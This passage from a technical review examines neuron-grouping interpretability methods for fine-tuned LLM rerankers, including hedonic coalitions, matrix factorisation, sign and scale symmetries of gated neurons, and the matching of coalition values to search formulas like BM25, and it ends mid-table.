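The distribution $D$ is also unclear. The published method section describes drawing groups of each size uniformly, an appendix describes drawing groups with high synergy more often, and the experiments keep the best tenth of the candidates. A guarantee for one of these distributions does not carry over to the others. The evidence for the coalitions therefore has to come from experiments.

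### Results for the rerankers

Chowdhury and colleagues divided the neurons in each of layers 7 to 14 of their three rank-8 models into coalitions for each of three tasks (covered-query-term ratio, term frequency and relevance). They compared the two hedonic partitions with random groups and with two standard clustering methods. K-means assigns neurons with similar activations to a fixed number of clusters, while hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the most similar clusters.

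They report two measures of synergy. Pairwise synergy is the average of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all pairs in a coalition. Ratio synergy is the sum of $\Delta_{ij}$ over ordered pairs divided by the sum of the neurons' separate effects. They measured the performance drop by reverting a coalition's neurons and testing the model on queries from the TREC 2019 and 2020 collections. The ranges below cover all three models and tasks.

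| Grouping | Pairwise synergy | Ratio synergy | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.41 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| K-means | −0.23 to −0.13 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.17 to −0.08 | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Hedonic, co-activation score | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Hedonic, ablation score | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

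The paper emphasises average gains of 0.29 in pairwise synergy and 0.49 in ratio synergy. It describes these in one place as gains over the strongest baseline, but an appendix identifies the baseline as k-means, which is the weakest on pairwise synergy. Random groups beat both clustering methods for every model and task, presumably because clustering puts together neurons that do similar things, while two random neurons rarely interact. Compared with random groups, the coalitions built from the ablation score gain about 0.13 in pairwise synergy and 0.38 in ratio synergy on average.

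Those coalitions should score higher on pairwise synergy because the method selects for it. The co-activation score is a fairer test because it does not use ablation. Its coalitions also have positive pairwise synergy in every case, but for LLaMA on term frequency the value is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for random groups. The random values have an uncertainty of about 0.05, so several of the other differences are also too small to be strong evidence.

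The performance drops are stronger evidence because they measure the effect on the task. For relevance, NDCG@10 falls by 0.14 to 0.17. Fine-tuning raised this score from 0.18 to about 0.75, so a single coalition would account for a quarter or more of the gain.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not specify which coalition that is. The figures could be averages over all coalitions or describe the most important one in a layer or in the whole model. The confidence intervals cover three training seeds, so they don't settle this. Each of the eight layers contains roughly 500 coalitions of at least two neurons, about 100 of them pairs, for a total of some 4,000. An average is therefore hard to believe, since it would mean that reverting a typical coalition removes a quarter of what the model had learned.

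If the figures describe selected coalitions, differences in group size make the comparison with the clustering methods unfair. The researchers gave the random groups the same sizes as the hedonic coalitions, but for the clustering methods they matched only the number of groups. K-means and hierarchical clustering produced groups of 20 to 45 neurons. Hedonic coalitions average 28 neurons, but each layer has one with more than 150, and reverting 150 neurons will usually do more damage than reverting 30. The comparison with random groups is therefore more reliable. It also shows a wider gap, with figures of at most 0.02 for random groups and at least 0.10 for the ablation-based coalitions.

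To test whether the grouping itself matters, control groups need to match the hedonic coalition in both the number of neurons and their individual effects. The ablation score favours neurons that fine-tuning changed a lot, so some coalitions may cause a larger drop only because their neurons are important individually or because one neuron dominates. If the coalition still causes a larger drop than these controls, the grouping matters.

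For the other two tasks, the drop in performance is an increase in mean squared error, which is difficult to compare between models without knowing the error each started from. On term frequency, the error after the short training run that Chowdhury and colleagues document was 0.00 for Pythia, 4.49 for LLaMA and 22.23 for Mistral. An increase of 0.13 would be a large loss for that Pythia model, while an increase of 0.12 would hardly matter for Mistral.

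### A smaller experiment with matched sizes

An appendix to the published paper describes an experiment that avoids several of these problems. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small, attention-free gated MLP to recognise handwritten MNIST digits, and it classified 98.8% of the test images correctly. They grouped the 256 entries of its residual stream, not the neurons of the MLP's wide inner layer. This time all methods produced groups of about eight entries, and the reported drops are averages over all groups in the three middle layers.

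| Grouping | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Pairwise synergy | Digit purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| K-means | 0.29 | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.33 | 0.021 | 0.52 |
| Hedonic, co-activation score | 0.57 | 0.036 | 0.71 |
| Hedonic, ablation score | 0.91 | 0.052 | 0.86 |

Digit purity is the share of the most common digit among the 128 images that give a group its highest mean activation. One group had its highest mean activation for 0 and 8, which share a round loop, and another for 3 and 7, which share a bar at the top. Purity fell to 0.20 in a network with random weights and to 0.23 in one trained on shuffled labels, so the method doesn't find digit-specific groups when training hasn't created any.

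In this network, 80,000 candidates are plenty, because each pair appears together about 45 times on average. Removing hedonic coalitions lowers the model's accuracy almost three times as much as removing hierarchical clusters of the same size, which is good evidence that the grouping matters. But the clusters also have higher pairwise synergy than random groups here, the reverse of the result for the rerankers, so clusters of similar units are not always redundant. Success with 256 units is also limited evidence about a layer of 14,336.

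### Why the printed formula leaves no synergy

The ablation score has a mathematical problem that better sampling would not fix. Chowdhury and colleagues don't measure synergy on the model's final output. They copy the weights $w$ and $b$ of its output head, which normally converts the last layer's vector into a relevance score, and apply them directly after the layer under study. They do this to find coalitions that are synergistic "at the point they are formed". In the notation of the gated MLP, this layer-local score is

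$$\ell = w \cdot \Bigl(h' + \sum_i a_i\,w_{out,i}\Bigr) + b,$$

where $h'$ is the residual stream before the MLP. Each neuron contributes its own term to the sum. Neurons in the same layer all read the same input and none of them affects another's activation, so reverting neuron $i$ changes only its own term. Call the resulting change in the score $d_i$. Reverting neuron $j$ changes the score by $d_j$, and reverting both changes it by exactly $d_i + d_j$. The synergy is then

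$$\Delta_{ij} = \ell - (\ell - d_i) - (\ell - d_j) + (\ell - d_i - d_j) = 0.$$

This holds for every input and every pair in the layer, whether ablation means reverting or zeroing. The approximation gives the same answer because the second derivative of a sum of separate terms is zero.

If all pair scores were zero, the algorithm would choose partners by its tie-breaking rule, which favours neurons with lower index numbers. The coalitions would be arbitrary and should do no better than random groups. But they score well above random on every measure, so the experiments must have used something other than the printed formula.

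One candidate is normalisation. Language models usually rescale the residual vector just before the output head, and if the copied head includes this step, the score is no longer linear. Suppose the vector is (6, 8), the head reads its first entry, and two neurons each contribute 1 to that entry. Without normalisation, the score falls from 6 to 5 when one neuron is missing and to 4 when both are. Dividing by the vector's length instead gives 0.600, 0.530 and 0.447, and the synergy is

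$$0.600 - 2(0.530) + 0.447 = -0.013.$$

The neurons now interact, but only because both affect the length of the vector, which doesn't show that they compute anything together. Alternatively, the researchers may have measured the score at the end of the model. Later layers could then combine the two contributions nonlinearly, and the synergy would be real, but it would be a property of those layers rather than of the point where the coalition forms. The printed definitions include neither step.

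The reported numbers are hard to reconcile with the definitions in other ways too. Pairwise and ratio synergy have the same sum in the numerator, so they should have the same sign unless the neurons' separate effects add up to a negative number. But for k-means, pairwise synergy is always negative and ratio synergy is always positive. This could happen if reverting single neurons usually raised the score, or if a few clusters had extreme ratios. The pairwise values also seem too large. A cluster of 30 neurons has 435 pairs, so an average of −0.23 per pair adds up to about −100, but the task's target lies between 0 and 1. The values were probably rescaled.

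Chowdhury and colleagues define ablation as zeroing in the preprint's appendix and as reverting in the published version, but the synergy figures are identical in both. They may only have corrected the wording. Until the exact score is clear, it is better not to treat the synergy values as measurements of cooperation. The partition based on co-activation avoids the problem because its pair score does not involve $\ell$, and its performance drops of 0.06 to 0.10 are still well above those of random groups.

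Anyone repeating the analysis could measure synergy on the full model's final output. This would be slower, but two neurons can have a nonzero joint effect there.

### Matrix factorisation and overlapping groups

Putting E in a group of its own was a consequence of allowing each neuron only one coalition. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use a method without this restriction. They record the activations of an MLP layer on $n$ tokens in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

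$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a feature, a list of weights giving how strongly each neuron takes part. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in one token. These amounts cannot be negative, so the method builds activations only by adding features. The weights in $Z$ can have either sign, which makes this a semi-nonnegative factorisation. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation requires both the weights and the data to be nonnegative, and Barez and colleagues point out that forcing activations to be nonnegative may distort them.

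Applied to the earlier example, one feature could contain C and D with weights of 1, and another D and E. If a token contains 2 units of the first feature and 1 of the second, the activations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ D \\ E \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron D's activation of 3 is the sum of 2 from one group and 1 from the other. Overlapping groups are a natural way to treat a polysemantic neuron, which a partition would have to assign to only one of its roles.

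The algorithm finds the matrices by updating $Z$ and $Y$ in turn, each time reducing the squared error between $A$ and $ZY$. It keeps only the largest few per cent of the weights in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero, so that each feature involves a limited set of neurons. Multiplying a feature by the down projection gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream.

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each feature from the inputs where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the activations on the fitting sentences better than those on the neutral ones. This is a weak test, since a feature with no meaning would pass about half the time, so the comparison with sparse autoencoders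 is more informative. The factorisation did about as well as large public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and better than autoencoders of its own size trained on the same data.

The researchers also amplified features while the models continued the phrase "I think that". They report that the text moved towards the described concept more reliably than with the public autoencoders or with a supervised method that uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept. For each feature, they tried seven strengths in both directions and counted only the best result, so the scores measure a feature's effect at the best setting tried. Barez and colleagues consider the method competitive in small evaluations but note that large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

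Features for different weekdays shared a core of neurons, and each had a few of its own that promoted or suppressed that day. A partition could not represent this overlap, because it would have to assign the core neurons to a single weekday or put them in a separate group. Applying the factorisation again to the features combined the JavaScript and Python features into a broader programming feature.

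Factorisation finds neurons that are active together, but it does not test whether their joint effect on the output is more than the sum of their separate effects. It also requires choosing the number of features in advance. Because Shafran and colleagues factorise complete activations, their features are not specific to fine-tuning. For a reranker, one could instead factorise the difference between the tuned and base activations.

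That difference should come from the neurons' activations, not from the shifts in their up pre-activations. A rank-8 update determines those shifts with eight numbers per token. Splitting each number into a positive and a negative part gives 16 nonnegative amounts, so 16 features would reproduce the shifts perfectly but only restate the adapter's arbitrary coordinates. The gate makes the activations less predictable, so factorising them can reveal structure beyond those coordinates.

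### Choosing a method

Matrix factorisation is usually the better starting point for a symbolic description. It allows a neuron to have more than one role, it has worked on large language models, and its features do not depend on a disputed synergy score. It is especially suitable for finding which quantities a layer represents, such as the number of matched query words.

Hedonic coalitions are more appropriate for finding which neurons the tuned model needs together, or when an application requires every neuron to belong to one group. The co-activation score is the safer version for now. It is also faster, taking 90 minutes to form the coalitions on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 280 minutes for the ablation score. With either score, the coalitions should be compared with random groups of the same sizes, and ideally with groups whose members are equally important on their own.

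Ordinary clustering is still useful for finding neurons that duplicate one another. Redundancy is a drawback when searching for synergy, but it makes a cluster easier to summarise, because replacing similar neurons with one number loses little information. Shafran and colleagues describe NeurFlow, a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues, as clustering neurons in convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters everywhere. Its results on those networks are not direct evidence about the gated MLPs of a language model.

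## Reducing a group to a single value

A group of 28 neurons produces 28 activations for every token, but a formula predicts only one number. A meta-neuron therefore consists of a group of neurons and a rule for reducing their activations to one number. The same group can lead to different formulas under different rules.

Part of the rule is how to combine a group's values across tokens. Suppose a group's value is 1 on every document word that matches a query word and 0 on all others. The earlier 50-word document contains "flights" twice and "Oslo" and "winter" once each. If each word is one token, the sum over tokens is 4, the average is 0.08 and the maximum is 1. The sum counts matches, the average equals the printed term-frequency target, and the maximum only records whether there is a match, so an analyst could find three different formulas for the same group. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury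 and colleagues define one mean activation per input but do not specify how they combine the tokens. The rest of this section assumes a single token or a fixed way of combining them.

### Four candidates

The simplest value is this mean activation:

$$m_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C} a_i.$$

The mean activation weights every neuron equally, regardless of the length of its output vector. Activations of 5 and −5 average to 0, although both neurons may be changing the residual stream considerably.

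A weighted sum can give some neurons more influence. The weights could come from the matrix factorisation of Shafran and colleagues, or from the first principal component, which is the combination of activations that varies most over a set of inputs. But these weights still ignore what the neurons write to the residual stream. If the weights are instead fitted to a target such as the covered-query-term ratio, the resulting match is not evidence that the group follows this ratio, because the fitting produced it.

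The group's output vector does describe what the neurons write:

$$o_C = \sum_{i\in C} a_i\,w_{out,i}.$$

The group's output vector contains everything that later layers receive from the group, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. Its norm is a single number, but it is the same whether the group adds a vector or subtracts it.

The fourth candidate is the part of the output vector that lies along a direction $v$ that the model reads:

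$$p_C = v\cdot o_C = \sum_{i\in C}(v\cdot w_{out,i})\,a_i.$$

This is also a weighted sum, but the weights come from the model. It discards any part of the output perpendicular to $v$, so the choice of $v$ matters.

The copied output head behind Chowdhury and colleagues' layer-local score already provides one direction. With it, the values of all groups in a layer add up to the MLP's total contribution, which is convenient here even though this additivity makes the score useless for measuring synergy. However, the head normally reads the residual stream only at the end of the model, and more than a dozen layers follow layer 14. A group may matter mainly because one of those layers uses its output. To study that effect, one could take $v$ from the gate or input vector of a later neuron, or use the average gradient of the final score with respect to the residual stream.

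### An arbitrary sign

The mean activation has a more basic problem in models with a gated MLP. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, negating both the input vector and the output vector of a gated neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged. The activation is proportional to $w_{in,i}\cdot h$, so negating $w_{in,i}$, the neuron's row of up weights, turns $a_i$ into $-a_i$. What the neuron adds to the residual stream is then

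$$(-a_i)(-w_{out,i}) = a_i\,w_{out,i},$$

as before. Both versions of the model give the same output for every input. Which one training produces is an accident, because random initial weights make either equally likely.

The following example has two neurons and three inputs. The second neuron's up and output weights change sign. The projections of the output vectors on $v$ are 0.5 and 0.25 at first, and the cosine between the output vectors is 0.1.

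| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of neuron 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Activations of neuron 2 | 2, 4, 6 | −2, −4, −6 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Mean activation | 1.5, 3, 4.5 | −0.5, −1, −1.5 |
| Projections of the output vectors on $v$ | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, −0.25 |
| Projected output of the group | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Co-activation pair score | 0.9 | −0.9 |

In this case the mean still follows the same quantity, with a different sign and scale. It can go more wrong than that. Earlier, two neurons with activations $c + u$ and $c - u$ had an average of exactly $c$, the quantity of interest. After the second neuron changes sign, the average is $u$, the unrelated part. An analyst would then find a formula for the wrong quantity, in a model that behaves exactly as before. The group's output vector shows why neither answer is right in general:

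$$o_C = c\,(w_{out,1}+w_{out,2}) + u\,(w_{out,1}-w_{out,2}).$$

The group passes on both quantities, and how much of each a later component receives depends on the direction it reads.

Subtracting the base model's activations doesn't help, because they change sign too. A group of 28 neurons has $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, equivalent combinations of signs.

The sign also affects which neurons are grouped together. In the example, the co-activation score falls from 0.9 to −0.9, which would turn a neuron's best match into one of its worst. Among the neurons that follow some quantity, about half should rise with it and half should fall, and the score tends to separate the two halves. Activations in such a coalition probably cancel less when averaged, because its members' signs mostly agree, but the coalition is missing many of the neurons that belong in it. Using the absolute value of the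 correlation fixes this. The ablation score doesn't have this flaw, because the derivative and the neuron's change from the base model both switch sign, so their product stays the same.

Failing to account for sign flips can cause many errors in practice. In Llama-type models, the entries of the residual stream can similarly be reordered and have their signs flipped without changing what the model computes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, made such changes to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to match old and new entries by the correlation of their activations. Ordinary correlation recovered about half of the matches, and absolute correlation recovered all of them.

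Pythia and the small MNIST network don't have this problem. Pythia's MLP has no gate, and its activation function gives about 1.95 for an input of 2 but −0.05 for −2, so changing the sign of the weights would change the model. The MNIST network's groups consist of residual-stream entries, and its last normalisation step subtracts the average of all entries, which according to Sweeney rules out flipping single entries. The clear digit groups in that network therefore don't show that mean activation works for the neurons of LLaMA or Mistral.

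### An arbitrary scale

One can also multiply a gated neuron's up weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, which makes its activation ten times larger without changing the model's output. Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists this rescaling among the exact symmetries of transformers. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that the gate weights can't be rescaled this way because SiLU of ten times a number is not ten times SiLU of that number.

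Rescaling a neuron leaves correlations unchanged, so it doesn't affect the co-activation score, but it changes the mean. If the second neuron in the example with $c$ and $u$ becomes ten times larger, the average is $5.5c - 4.5u$, and the two unrelated parts no longer cancel. A principal component would also give the enlarged neuron far too much weight, unless every neuron's activations were first divided by their standard deviation. The component's weights do adapt to changes of sign. In the factorisation by Shafran and colleagues, the weights can also take either sign, so flipping a neuron's sign doesn't affect the amounts of each feature. Rescaling does affect them, because a larger neuron contributes more to the squared error.

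Kim uses such symmetries as a test. He rewrites a model in an equivalent form, confirms that its predictions stay the same, and checks whether a measurement does too. His measurements are gradient sizes, which researchers use to decide which attention heads to remove. For one sentiment classifier, the choices based on two equivalent versions differed in four of 22 heads. One of the resulting models had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, close to guessing between two classes. The same test would suit a meta-neuron. Researchers could change the signs and scales of its neurons at random and reject any value that changes as a result.

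| Value | What it loses | Changes with sign? | Changes with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Differences between neurons, and everything about their output vectors | Yes | Yes |
| First principal component | Other variation in the activations, and everything about the output vectors | Only its overall sign | Yes, unless standardised |
| Output vector | Which neurons produced the output | No | No |
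| Projected output | The output at right angles to the chosen direction | No | No |

For a gated model, the projected output is usually the best choice. Unlike the mean activation, it also reflects changes that fine-tuning makes to the output weights.

### Checking that one number is enough

Any single value assumes that the group does one thing. An analyst can check this by recording the group's output vector on many inputs and calculating how much of the total variance lies along one direction:

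$$\text{share}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot o_C)}{\text{total variance of } o_C},$$

where $v$ has length 1. The first principal component of the output vectors gives the highest possible share. If that is low, no direction will capture the group well. If it is high but the share for the chosen $v$ is low, the group mostly writes something that this particular reader ignores.

A large group needs very strong correlations to pass. Suppose 28 neurons have perpendicular output vectors and contributions of equal size, and every pair of activations has the same correlation $\rho$. The best direction then carries a share of

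$$\frac{1 + 27\rho}{28}.$$

This is 4% for uncorrelated neurons, 52% for a correlation of 0.5, and 90% for a correlation of 0.9. The co-activation score favours perpendicular output vectors, so its coalitions probably need high correlations of this kind.

Variance alone can't show whether one value is enough, because the model may depend on a direction in which the group's output varies little. A second check is whether the group has the same effect on inputs where it has the same value. The analyst finds two such inputs, takes the group's activations from one, and inserts them into the model's run on the other. If the value contains everything that matters, the final score should hardly change. For comparison, the analyst also swaps activations between inputs with different values. If these swaps move the score by 0.10 on average and the equal-value swaps move it by 0.01, the single value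 is probably sufficient. If both move it by 0.10, the value misses most of what the group does, and even a perfect formula for it would explain little. The analyst should then describe the group with two values or divide it further.

Chowdhury and colleagues report neither check for their coalitions, so it is an open question how many of them a single number can represent.

### Following meta-neurons from layer to layer

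*Hedonic Neurons* also tries to trace coalitions through the network, to see whether a unit in one layer continues in the next. For a coalition $C$ in one layer and $C'$ in the layer after it, the method calculates an interaction mass:

$$M(C,C') = \frac{1}{|C|\,|C'|}\sum_{p\in C}\sum_{q\in C'}\bigl(|W_{up}[q,p]| + |W_{gate}[q,p]|\bigr)\,A_p.$$

The formula is meant to measure how strongly the neurons $q$ in the later coalition read the earlier coalition's output. The weights belong to the later layer, and $A_p$ is an average absolute activation.

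The printed formula doesn't quite do this. In the preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues define $p$ as a neuron of the earlier layer, but the columns of the two matrices correspond to the 4,096 entries of the residual stream, not to the layer's 14,336 neurons. The published version redefines $p$ as a residual-stream entry and $A_p$ as the average size of that entry. The researchers add in a footnote that they first convert each coalition's contribution to the residual stream, but $A_p$ as defined describes the whole stream, including the contributions of every other component. Pythia has no gate matrix, so its version of the formula must be different.

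Absolute values also hide cancellation. If a coalition adds 1 to two entries and a neuron weights them by 1 and −1, the neuron receives a net input of 0, but the formula gives 2. Absolute values remove the sign problem but not the scale problem, since multiplying a neuron's up weights by 10 increases its apparent input without changing the model.

The algorithm then pairs each coalition with at most one partner in the next layer, using the one-to-one matching that maximizes total interaction mass. For each matched pair, α is the share of the earlier coalition's output that goes to its partner, and β is the share of the partner's input that comes from the earlier coalition. The thresholds are 0.7 for "high" and 0.1 for "low".

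| Event | α | β | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist | High | High | The unit continues as one unit |
| Split | Low | High | The unit divides among several |
| Merge | High | Low | Several units combine |
| Vanish | Low | Low | The unit has no clear successor |

A pair with α and β both equal to 0.4 fits none of these definitions. The reported percentages still add up to 100, so such pairs must have gone into one of the four categories.

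Between layers 7 and 14, typically 60 to 75% of coalitions vanish at each step (the full range is 47 to 78%). Another 17 to 51% split, 1 to 12% persist, and at most 0.5% merge. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that deeper MLPs act mainly as filters that discard or refine features, but they describe the analysis as exploratory.

### Do deeper layers filter features?

If filtering increased with depth, the share of vanishing coalitions should rise. These are the averages over the three tasks for the two gated models:

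| Layers | Mistral | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 58.5% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 9 | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| 9 to 10 | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| 10 to 11 | 70.9% | 64.5% |
| 11 to 12 | 72.2% | 70.8% |
| 12 to 13 | 57.3% | 72.2% |
| 13 to 14 | 69.3% | 74.5% |

LLaMA's share dips and then returns almost to where it started. Mistral's falls at first, climbs to 72.2% by layer 12 and then drops by 15 percentage points. The paper states that disappearance increases after layer 12, which is true for LLaMA but not for Mistral's next step.

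Pythia's results are not a third independent test. All 84 of its percentages are within one point of the average of the Mistral and LLaMA figures, and most are within 0.1. Separately trained models would not normally agree this closely, especially when one has a different kind of MLP. The paper doesn't mention this. The researchers have released their coalition files, so someone could recalculate the figures.

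Even a consistent rise would be hard to interpret, because the method makes vanishing the likely outcome. If a coalition influenced all of the roughly 500 coalitions in the next layer equally, each would receive 0.2% of its output and get 0.2% of its own input from it, far below the 10% threshold. The coalition would then count as vanished even though it affected the entire next layer. To avoid this, it needs a connection at least 50 times stronger than an even spread would give. The obvious control is to track random groups of the same sizes, but the table includes no such baseline. If 70% of random groups also vanish, the result has nothing to do with coalitions. An even spread would not produce the many splits, though, so either some connections are much more concentrated or the in-between cases were counted as splits.

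Merges are rare for a similar reason. Suppose coalitions A and B send all their output to the same target, and each supplies half of the target's input. The matching can pair only one of them with the target. If it pairs A, then α is 1 and β is 0.5, which is too high for a merge. The matching must then give B another partner, to which B sends nothing, so B counts as vanished. The method records a merge only if the matched coalition supplies at most a tenth of the target's input. With equal contributions, that requires at least ten coalitions, and all but one would go unrecorded.

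The word "vanish" is also misleading in a network with a residual stream. A coalition's output stays in the stream until something cancels it, and much later layers can still read it, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The table only tracks what happens to existing coalitions, so it can't show that deeper layers create few new ones. If each layer has about 500 coalitions and most of the previous layer's vanish, many of the 500 may well be new.

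Neurons that remove what they detect would be direct evidence of filtering. Gerstner and Schütze looked for these in 12 models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by comparing each neuron's input and output vectors. A neuron strengthens what it detects in the residual stream if the two vectors point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Strengthening dominates in the early and middle layers, and later layers tend towards weakening. This supports some filtering late in the network, but strengthening is probably more common in most of layers 7 to 14 of a 32-layer model. These results are for the models' general weights, not the reranking update.

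Projected output would be a better way to track a meta-neuron. One could increase this output slightly in layer 7 and measure how much of the increase remains along the same direction in each later layer. If the increase shrinks faster than an equally large change in a random direction, the later layers are removing it.

### Another use of "meta-neuron"

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "meta-neurons" differently in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a separate diffusion model, which learns to remove artificial noise from its input, on a billion residual-stream activations from a Llama model. They call this network a meta-model, and their "meta-neurons" are its MLP neurons, not groups of neurons in the language model.

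Luo and colleagues tested how well a single unit's value could predict the answer to each of 113 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it concerns a baseball player. They used a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect unit scores 1. For Llama 8B, the best meta-neurons averaged 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own MLP neurons and 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features. The test fits a sign and scale for each unit, so the arbitrary sign of a gated neuron doesn't affect its score. Meta-neurons may be easier to describe in words, but they are less suitable for explaining what fine-tuned neurons do, because each one is computed nonlinearly from the whole residual stream and its value can't be divided into contributions from particular neurons of the language model.

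## Matching or fitting an algebraic formula

To find a formula for a group that has a single value per input, an analyst can compare that value with quantities that already have a formula, such as the covered-query-term ratio. An analyst can also use symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short new formula that fits the value well. *Hedonic Neurons* uses only comparison. Researchers have used symbolic regression mostly in the sciences and have so far rarely tried it on transformers.

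### Comparing coalitions with known search quantities

Search researchers have many formulas to compare with. One of the best known is BM25, which scores a document by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\mathrm{BM25} = \sum_t \mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{(k+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_t}{\mathrm{tf}_t + k\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar L)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $L$ is the document's length and $\bar L$ is the average length. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for rare words. The constant $k$ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score is lowered for long documents.

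Chowdhury and colleagues take their candidates from MSLR, a Microsoft collection of data for training search rankers. They correlate a coalition's mean activation $a_C$ with each quantity $f_j$ on the list and keep the highest squared correlation:

$$R^2(C) = \max_j\,\mathrm{Corr}^2(a_C, f_j).$$

They call this the coalition's alignment. In a separate test, they use the coalition values to predict the task's target. The table gives the range of alignment across all three models and tasks, and the range of prediction results across the three tasks after averaging over the models.

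| Grouping | Alignment | $R^2$ for predicting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| K-means | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Hedonic, co-activation score | 0.38 to 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| Hedonic, ablation score | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.47 |

The hedonic coalitions match known quantities much better than the other groups. Choosing the best match from a list inflates every score, but random groups go through the same selection and reach only 0.07, so selection can't explain most of the difference.

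Many search quantities rise and fall together, so it is hard to know which one a coalition follows. Suppose a coalition has a squared correlation of 0.61 with the covered-query-term ratio, 0.60 with the number of matched words and 0.58 with BM25. The ratio would count as the match, although its correlation is only slightly higher than the others. The paper reports neither the best match for each coalition nor how close the next candidates came.

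Even if the match were certain, it would not be a formula for the coalition's value. An alignment of 0.67 leaves a third of the coalition's variance unexplained, and 0.55 leaves 45%. Predicting the coalition's value from the matched quantity with the best straight line therefore still gives a typical error 57 to 67% as large as always guessing the average.

Some of the unexplained variance could come from a curved relationship, since correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose a coalition's value is exactly $\mathrm{tf}/(\mathrm{tf}+1)$, which is half of BM25's count term with $k = 1$ and $b = 0$. For a word that occurs 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times, the value is 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 or 0.8. The squared correlation with the plain count is 0.81, even though the count completely determines the value. An analyst who just compares the coalition with a list of candidates would find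 the exact formula only if the list contained that curve.

### Predicting the task from coalition values

For the prediction test, Chowdhury and colleagues use ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. If $A(x)$ is the list of coalition values on input $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat y(x) = w^\top A(x).$$

They fit the weights $w$ on MS MARCO and test them on the TREC queries. The resulting formula describes the target, not the coalitions. For instance, it might give the ratio, which already has a known formula, as 0.3 times one coalition's value minus 0.1 times another's, and neither of those values would have a known formula.

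The predictions are also weak for models trained to output the quantity being predicted. For the ratio, the coalitions based on the ablation score reach an $R^2$ of 0.43. The group's earlier probing study recovered the same ratio with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.98 from single layers of other rerankers, which had not been trained to output it. Besides the difference in models, the probing study used the full residual stream, and the coalition test moves to new collections of queries. Still, the gap suggests that averaging neurons into coalitions may discard much of the relevant information.

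### High alignment despite large errors

The alignment scores are hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy. For the ratio, the coalitions have nearly the same alignment in Mistral (0.61) and Pythia (0.63), but the mean squared error is 10.94 for Mistral (down from 36.92 before fine-tuning) and 0.05 for Pythia. This means Mistral's typical error is about 3.3 and Pythia's about 0.2. Term frequency shows the same mismatch, with alignments of 0.59 and 0.60 although Mistral's error is again far larger.

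The errors come from the shorter training run, so the two sets of figures may describe different models, and Mistral may have learned the ratio with more training.

Alternatively, Mistral may represent the ratio well but output it on the wrong scale. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset. If the model always answered with the ratio plus 3.3, its squared error would be about 10.9, but its correlation with the ratio would be perfect.

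Fine-tuning may also have had little to do with the alignment. A base model may already represent which words occur in both the query and the document, so its neurons could match search quantities before any training on rankings. Calculating the alignment of the same groups in the base model would test this, but the paper doesn't report that calculation. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Alignment is highest for relevance (0.63 to 0.67), which has no formula, and lowest for term frequency (0.55 to 0.60), which has one. If training on a formula created neurons that compute it, we would expect the reverse.

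### Telling similar formulas apart

Even with a well-trained model and a high alignment, similar formulas would be hard to tell apart. For instance, the ratio and the number of matched words correlate perfectly when every query has four words, and a little variation in query length hardly helps. If queries have five or six words and every possible number of matches occurs once at each length, the squared correlation is still 0.97. With an alignment of around 0.6, nobody could tell which of the two a coalition follows.

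For a relevance model, there may be no reason to prefer either the match count or its ratio to query length. A reranker orders documents for the same query, and dividing all their match counts by that query's length doesn't change the order. A model trained to output the ratio needs the division, so it is better suited to the question.

The solution is to choose inputs for which the candidate formulas give different values. The table includes a third candidate, the number of query words missing from the document.

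| Words in query | Matched words | Ratio | Missing words |
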